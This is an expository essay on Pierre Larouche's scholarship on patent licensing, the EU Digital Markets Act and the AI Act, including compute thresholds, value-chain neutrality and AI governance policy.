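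A phone maker may use the patent without a licence because the two sides cannot agree on a rate. The owner can then ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop selling the phones. A manufacturer facing such an order may accept an excessive royalty. But if courts never granted injunctions, manufacturers could use the technology for years and pay only after losing a lawsuit.

In 2014, while a patent dispute between the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was before the Court of Justice, Larouche and N. Zingales published an article whose title called on the Court to set "fair and reasonable presumptions". With a presumption, both sides know in advance whose conduct a judge will accept unless the other side proves otherwise. In 2015 the Court set out steps with much the same purpose. The patent owner must warn the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is willing to take a licence, make a written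 offer that explains the royalty. A manufacturer that rejects the offer must promptly make a counter-offer and provide security for past and continuing use. If the owner has followed these steps and the manufacturer has not, the owner can seek an injunction without abusing a dominant position.

These steps govern the negotiation but do not set the price. In 2013, the American scholars Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro proposed that standards bodies require arbitration in which each side names a rate and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. This makes extreme demands risky. But compulsory arbitration denies the parties access to the courts, and its results are often secret, so other licensees learn little. Larouche, J. Padilla and R.S. Taffett questioned in 2014 whether such arbitration was a reasonable alternative.

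Larouche later turned to standards organisations, co-writing a 2019 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how they are governed and make their patent policies. The subject is contentious because members' interests conflict. The engineering association IEEE restricted injunctions in 2015, major patent owners objected to both the rule and how it was adopted, and the IEEE relaxed it in 2022. Deciding by simple majority would let whichever side sends more members set the terms for the other. Larouche's 2022 article with Justus Baron and J.L. Contreras therefore deals with balance among the interests in a standards body and its importance for competition law.

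In a 2023 report for CERRE, Baron and Larouche examine the European standardisation system. The EU had just decided that only delegates of national standards bodies could take the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. Supporters of the rule wanted to limit the influence of large companies from outside Europe. But it also gives less say to the firms with the most technical knowledge, and a standard they do not support may be of little use outside Europe.

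### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the kind of firm that the Commission had dealt with case by case in Microsoft and Google. It covers "core platform services", including search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The Commission designates the largest providers as gatekeepers, mainly based on their turnover or market value and their number of users. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties. For example, they may not rank their own products above rivals' products, and they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission can fine a firm that breaches these duties up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, without having to define a market or prove harm.

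In *The European Digital Markets Act: A Revolution Grounded on Traditions*, Larouche and de Streel (2021) analysed the Commission's proposal and found that many of its choices were in line with the EU's regulatory tradition. According to CERRE (2022), the article won its category in the Antitrust Writing Awards, for which 60 experts reviewed 600 articles.

One of these traditions is ordoliberalism, a German school of thought in which the state should keep markets open and competitive on principle, even where closing them might temporarily lower prices. Another is the preference for imposing duties on companies' conduct over breaking companies up. The main departure from tradition is central enforcement by the Commission, since national authorities apply most EU rules for regulated industries. The authors thought central enforcement was sensible for a handful of global firms.

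They were less comfortable with the proposal's foundations and called it "a lost child of competition law". It had neither the clear policy goals of sector regulation nor competition law's long experience of individual cases. It listed conduct drawn from a few cases and prohibited it for every gatekeeper.

In *The European Digital Markets Act proposal*, De Streel and Larouche (2021) recommended adding general prohibitions to the 18 detailed duties, for example on conduct that makes it harder for users to switch. EU consumer law already combines 35 listed practices with a broader ban. They wanted the Commission to fit duties to each firm after testing its plans with business users and competitors, and to be able to drop duties that no longer served a purpose. They also proposed a defence for gatekeepers that could show their conduct did not harm open markets or fairness. The prize-winning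 article added proposals for more interoperability and for a role for national authorities in handling complaints.

The law adopted in 2022 met some of these wishes. It requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones on request and allows national competition authorities to investigate breaches. It does not include the general prohibitions or the defence.

Critics attacked the DMA more fundamentally. *The Digital Markets Act* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicted that special rules for a few digital firms would deter innovation and hold back smaller companies. *Steering in the Fog*, from the American research centre ICLE, objected that the law removes the effects analysis and efficiency defences available in competition law.

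Larouche and de Streel accept that gatekeepers may innovate less, but they also consider what society gets in return. App developers and sellers can innovate with less fear that the platform will copy or exclude them. A disruptor may also benefit from duties written for other purposes. For example, merchants could take the data they obtain from Amazon to a new platform for second-hand or locally made goods. They think it wise to keep every route to innovation open because nobody can predict where the next innovation will come from. Their proposed defence answers part of ICLE's objection, but it is narrow because a short-term efficiency gain would not be enough.

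The gatekeeper duties began to apply in March 2024. The authors had feared that the test would catch too many firms, because the Commission expected it to cover 10 to 15. By May 2024 the Commission had designated seven. Enforcement has been faster than under competition law. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, 13 months after it opened the investigations, whereas the Google Shopping decision took more than six years.

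However, the list of duties has not been enough by itself. In March 2025, after consulting developers and competitors on a draft, the Commission had to set out in detail how Apple must open iPhone functions to other companies' devices. It began similar procedures for Google in January 2026. These procedures are slow and technical, but they are close to the tailoring that de Streel and Larouche had recommended.

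The critics can point to iPhone Mirroring, which displays a phone's screen on a computer. Apple withheld it from EU users in 2024 and blamed the DMA. That loss is easier to see than products that exist only because a developer gained access, and it is too early to credit the DMA with disrupting any gatekeeper.

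## Université de Montréal and the papers on AI regulation

Larouche left Tilburg in 2017 for the Université de Montréal, where he is professor of law and innovation and directs the doctoral programme in innovation, science, technology and law. He was associate dean from 2019 to 2024 and led the reform of the law degree. His biography in *AI Governance and Geopolitics*, a paper he published with CERRE in May 2026, shows no change of post. He has also given evidence on Canadian competition law to the House of Commons industry committee, including on Bill C-352, a private member's bill to tighten that law.

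Between February 2025 and May 2026, Larouche wrote three papers on AI for CERRE, one of them with two colleagues. All three deal with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

### The AI Act as a dialogue

The AI Act sets duties according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, in which people are disadvantaged because of a rating of their behaviour. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, count as high-risk. Their providers must check before sale that the system meets a list of requirements, and monitor it afterwards. Chatbot providers must make clear that users are dealing with a machine. Most other systems can go on sale without a prior check under the Act.

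Many of the requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act gives no figure. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications must therefore decide what accuracy is appropriate, document its reasons and defend them if an authority asks. In his February 2025 paper, *Legal Framework for an Effective Implementation of the AI Act*, Larouche treats this process, in which firms turn broad principles into practice in a dialogue with the authorities, as the core of the law. According to the summary in CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025), he wants the EU to spell out this "responsible innovation" approach.

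A dialogue between the authority and the firm suits a technology that changes faster than a legislature can amend its laws, and it lets firms comply in different ways. But the firm usually knows far more about its product than the authority does, and can use that advantage. Small firms may also prefer a fixed rule to a dialogue that requires lawyers.

Technical standards should supply much of the missing detail. European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a firm complies if it follows a standard the Commission has accepted. Codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built into many products. Larouche's paper recommends that the Commission assess both properly before endorsing them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns more sharply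 that heavy reliance on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight.

The Commission's assessment is a real safeguard, but it comes after years of drafting. Rejecting a standard at that point would leave firms with nothing to follow, so the Commission has a strong reason to accept it. The standards for high-risk systems were late, and until they were ready, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the EU institutions agreed on 7 May 2026 to move the main group of high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

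Larouche also expected governance to fragment by sector, with different authorities applying the Act to, for example, banks and medical devices. He recommended stronger coordination across borders. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a related risk that enforcement could be uneven between member states, because national authorities still do most of it. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases, and a European board issues common guidance.

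The May 2026 agreement goes further towards sector rules by letting the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. Larouche welcomed this direction in his paper that month. A lift manufacturer that adds AI to its product already knows the safety rules for lifts, while a specialised AI firm is familiar with the AI Act. Relying on the lift rules therefore strengthens the manufacturer's position with its AI supplier. This is compatible with his 2025 advice, but it makes the coordination he asked for then more necessary.

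### Technological neutrality and the value chain

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Zach Meyers, Daniel Schnurr and Larouche examined whether the Act can survive changes in the technology. They distinguished three meanings of technological neutrality, the subject of van der Haar's doctoral thesis at Tilburg. Meyers is CERRE's research director, and Schnurr is a professor of information systems.

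Neutrality can be a ban on discrimination, which requires the law to treat technologies alike if they do the same job. It can be a drafting rule, which requires laws that will still make sense after the technology has changed. It can also mean that the state should leave the direction of innovation to firms and their customers. A law can be neutral in one of these senses but not another. For example, a ban on both petrol and electric cars would not discriminate between them, but it would steer innovation.

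In practice all three lead to similar advice, such as defining things by what they do. The AI Act follows this advice in its definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content or decisions, whether they rely on logical rules or on learning from data.

The paper's new idea is value-chain neutrality, which extends the principle to how work is divided among suppliers, model makers, system providers and users. Technologies that do the same job may need different divisions of labour. Office software, for instance, can run on the customer's own computer or on a supplier's servers. A law written for one arrangement may hinder the other, even if it never mentions a technology.

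Meyers and colleagues take their main example from telephony. The EU's 2002 telecommunications rules defined an "electronic communications service" as a paid service consisting wholly or mainly in conveying signals over networks. A telephone company fitted this definition because it carried its customers' calls. Skype supplied software, and the calls travelled over an internet connection that the customer bought from someone else. According to Meyers and colleagues, internet telephony therefore fell outside the definition, and telephone companies complained for years that competitors offered the same thing without having the same duties.

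The judgment they cite does not support this account. In *Skype Communications v IBPT* (2019), the Court of Justice had to classify SkypeOut, a service for calling ordinary telephone numbers over the internet. It held that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service, because Skype charged for it and had agreements with the telecoms operators that delivered the calls. Eight days later the Court held that Google's Gmail was not one, so the authors are right that some internet services fell outside the definition. Their mistake about Skype is a little surprising because the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT, which won the case, was one of the paper's supporters.

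The example still supports their argument when the facts are corrected. SkypeOut's legal status depended partly on Skype's contracts with other companies, which the caller never saw. A free call between two Skype users could serve the same purpose, but the ruling did not cover it. The EU's 2018 telecommunications code covers both kinds of call under a wider definition, but it still imposes lighter duties on services that do not use telephone numbers.

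The AI Act had a similar problem before it became law. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that one firm would develop a system for a known purpose and be responsible for it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the proposal was still before Parliament and Council. It showed that many companies could build systems on one company's model, for purposes the model maker had not foreseen. System providers argued that they could not be responsible for faults in the model, and model makers replied that the risk arose only in the finished system. The legislature added separate duties for general-purpose models, and the Act now assigns duties along a chain from model provider to system provider to deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

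Meyers and colleagues show that this chain already fits badly. Platforms such as Hugging Face, which offers thousands of models, and Amazon Bedrock, which gives access to models from many suppliers, have no clear place in it. AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, may do both high-risk and harmless work in the same day. Much of their risk depends on the deployer, who decides what they may do, but the Act puts most duties on the provider.

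The Act also leaves a gap in what firms must tell each other. If a general advice chatbot built on a fairly small model contributes to a user's death, its provider may have to inform the authorities under general product rules, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the model maker. A model maker that hears of the death has no duty to warn other companies using the same model.

The paper proposes keeping one firm mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several firms don't repeat the same checks. After that, everyone in the chain should have to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. The paper also proposes a common incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Larouche knew the underlying difficulty from tort law. In *Fairchild*, each employer could point to asbestos exposure at another employer. A duty to share information makes that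 defence harder, but it doesn't determine who has to pay compensation.

### Measuring risk by training compute

The paper's strongest criticism concerns how the Act identifies the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary computer calculations). Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission uses 10²³ operations as an indication, together with the kind of output the model produces.

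A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts in training) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. One with 8 billion parameters and the same data needs about 7.2 × 10²³, which is far below it.

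Meyers and colleagues object that the smaller model may have been distilled from the larger one, meaning that it was trained to produce similar results at a fraction of the cost. It may then have some of the larger model's dangers without triggering the presumption. The Commission's guidelines cover distillation by the original provider, but not by another company. Firms may also try to stay under the threshold instead of reducing the risk. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a better simple measure, because it is neutral between technologies, harder to manipulate and related to how many people a fault could affect.

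There is still a good case for the compute threshold, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins and outsiders can check the figure. The paper itself cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's argument that compute is useful as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The Act partly works this way, since the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group. User numbers are known only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm, and they are a poor measure of the risk from a model that a single user could use for a serious attack.

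The authors expect the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, to gradually replace the threshold with direct assessments, which is feasible because few companies make such models. Direct assessments would probably be more accurate, but they would also give officials more discretion and companies more reason to lobby them.

Neutrality can also hide political choices. The paper mentions in a footnote that the old telephone rules gave internet telephony more freedom to challenge the former monopolies. Treating everyone alike took away some of that advantage, and whether this was an improvement depends on how much one wants new competitors. AI models raise the same problem. A company that offers access only through its own servers can watch for misuse, but one that publishes its model for download largely cannot. The legislature has to decide whether to discourage publication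 with equal monitoring duties or encourage it with lighter duties for published models. The paper accepts that other goals can outweigh neutrality, but its principle gives little help in deciding when.

### State control and private power

In the May 2026 paper, Larouche turned from the design of the AI Act to the ways in which states govern AI. He distinguishes two levers. A state can control AI directly, mainly through regulation, if it has both the will and the means. It can also influence how much power private firms hold, mainly through competition law and, in the EU, the Digital Markets Act. Governments usually discuss these levers separately. Combining them gives four positions:

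| State control | Private power | What Larouche places there |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Concentrated | The present situation, as many governments see it |
| Strong | Concentrated | The AI Act, taken by itself |
| Strong | Dispersed | China, with US federal policy moving towards it |
| Weak to moderate | Dispersed | His recommendation for the EU |

China has treated AI as a national project since its 2017 development plan and uses private firms to carry it out. In Larouche's reading, US federal policy moved closer to this approach with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presents AI as a race with China and covers everything from energy supply and chips to software. "Middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore face powerful foreign firms they can hardly control, so they rely mostly on guidelines and existing laws. The EU has the strictest AI law and also tries to disperse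 private power through competition law and the Digital Markets Act.

Larouche advises the EU to form an alliance with the middle powers and combine moderate control with a more competitive AI industry, rather than copy China or the United States. He argues that a hospital or a car maker needs good, affordable AI and gains little from having a European giant supply it. He therefore wants the EU to promote open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they make it easier to switch suppliers. He thinks competition could turn AI into an ordinary commodity, though he concedes that the technology may continue to favour a few very large firms.

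Amazon, Microsoft, IBPT and the IT company TCS supported both this paper and the one on neutrality, and Samsung contributed to the later one. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to many companies' models through their cloud services, so they could profit if models became cheap and interchangeable. But Larouche also calls for continued enforcement of the DMA, which binds both companies as gatekeepers.

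The main weakness of the scheme is the word "dispersed". China has some of the world's largest technology companies, but Larouche counts private power there as dispersed because the firms are subordinate to the state and have little power of their own. He applies the same label to firms that collude with the state. A country can therefore move from "concentrated" to "dispersed" without any new competitor entering the market. China and the EU he hopes for are on the same side of the figure for opposite reasons. It would be clearer to measure separately how many firms share the market and how independent they are of the government.

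His reading of US policy has the same problem. The May 2026 paper cites the public dispute of February 2026 between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic as evidence that Washington intends to interfere more in the running of private firms. The dispute fits that view, but a company that quarrels with the government in public is still a separate private power. By Larouche's own definitions, this looks more like a strong state facing powerful firms than like the Chinese model.

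### AI risk in the papers

Larouche treats AI safety mainly as one of several aims of regulation. The May 2026 paper lists the prevention of harm beside innovation, industrial policy and national security, and mentions "existential" risks to humanity as the far end of a range that begins with ordinary product risks. He does not estimate how likely existential risks are or discuss how they might arise.

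Alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, gets slightly more attention. In the 2025 paper, Larouche and his co-authors argue that nobody can list all the risks of a general-purpose agent in advance, so regulators would have to aim for alignment instead. They consider this difficult because it raises basic moral questions, such as whether an agent negotiating for its user may lie. In 2026 he gives alignment as a reason to have open-weight models from more countries, since Chinese ones are so prevalent. He does not explain why, but seems to be thinking of the values a model takes from its makers.

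His case for dispersion also rests on the risk that, if a government or a few firms choose the direction of the technology, one mistake can lead everyone into a dead end. With many developers, some will probably choose better. His work on disruptive innovation uses the same reasoning, which is persuasive as long as each failure mainly hurts the firm responsible.

It works less well for accidents that harm everyone. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one is

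1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent for five developers and 39 per cent for fifty. These figures are only illustrative, and smaller developers might well be less dangerous individually. But diversity alone does not reduce this kind of risk. Larouche acknowledges that many firms are harder for a state to monitor than a few, and that many competing systems might together behave in ways nobody foresaw. He treats the second possibility mostly as an opportunity for innovation.

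Open-weight models illustrate the difficulty, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to his May 2026 paper, opinions are divided on how close the models on platforms such as Hugging Face come to the leading ones, though they seem good enough for specific uses. The smaller the gap, the more likely AI is to become a commodity, as Larouche hopes. But a smaller gap also leaves regulators less time to learn what a new model can do before anyone can download something similar.
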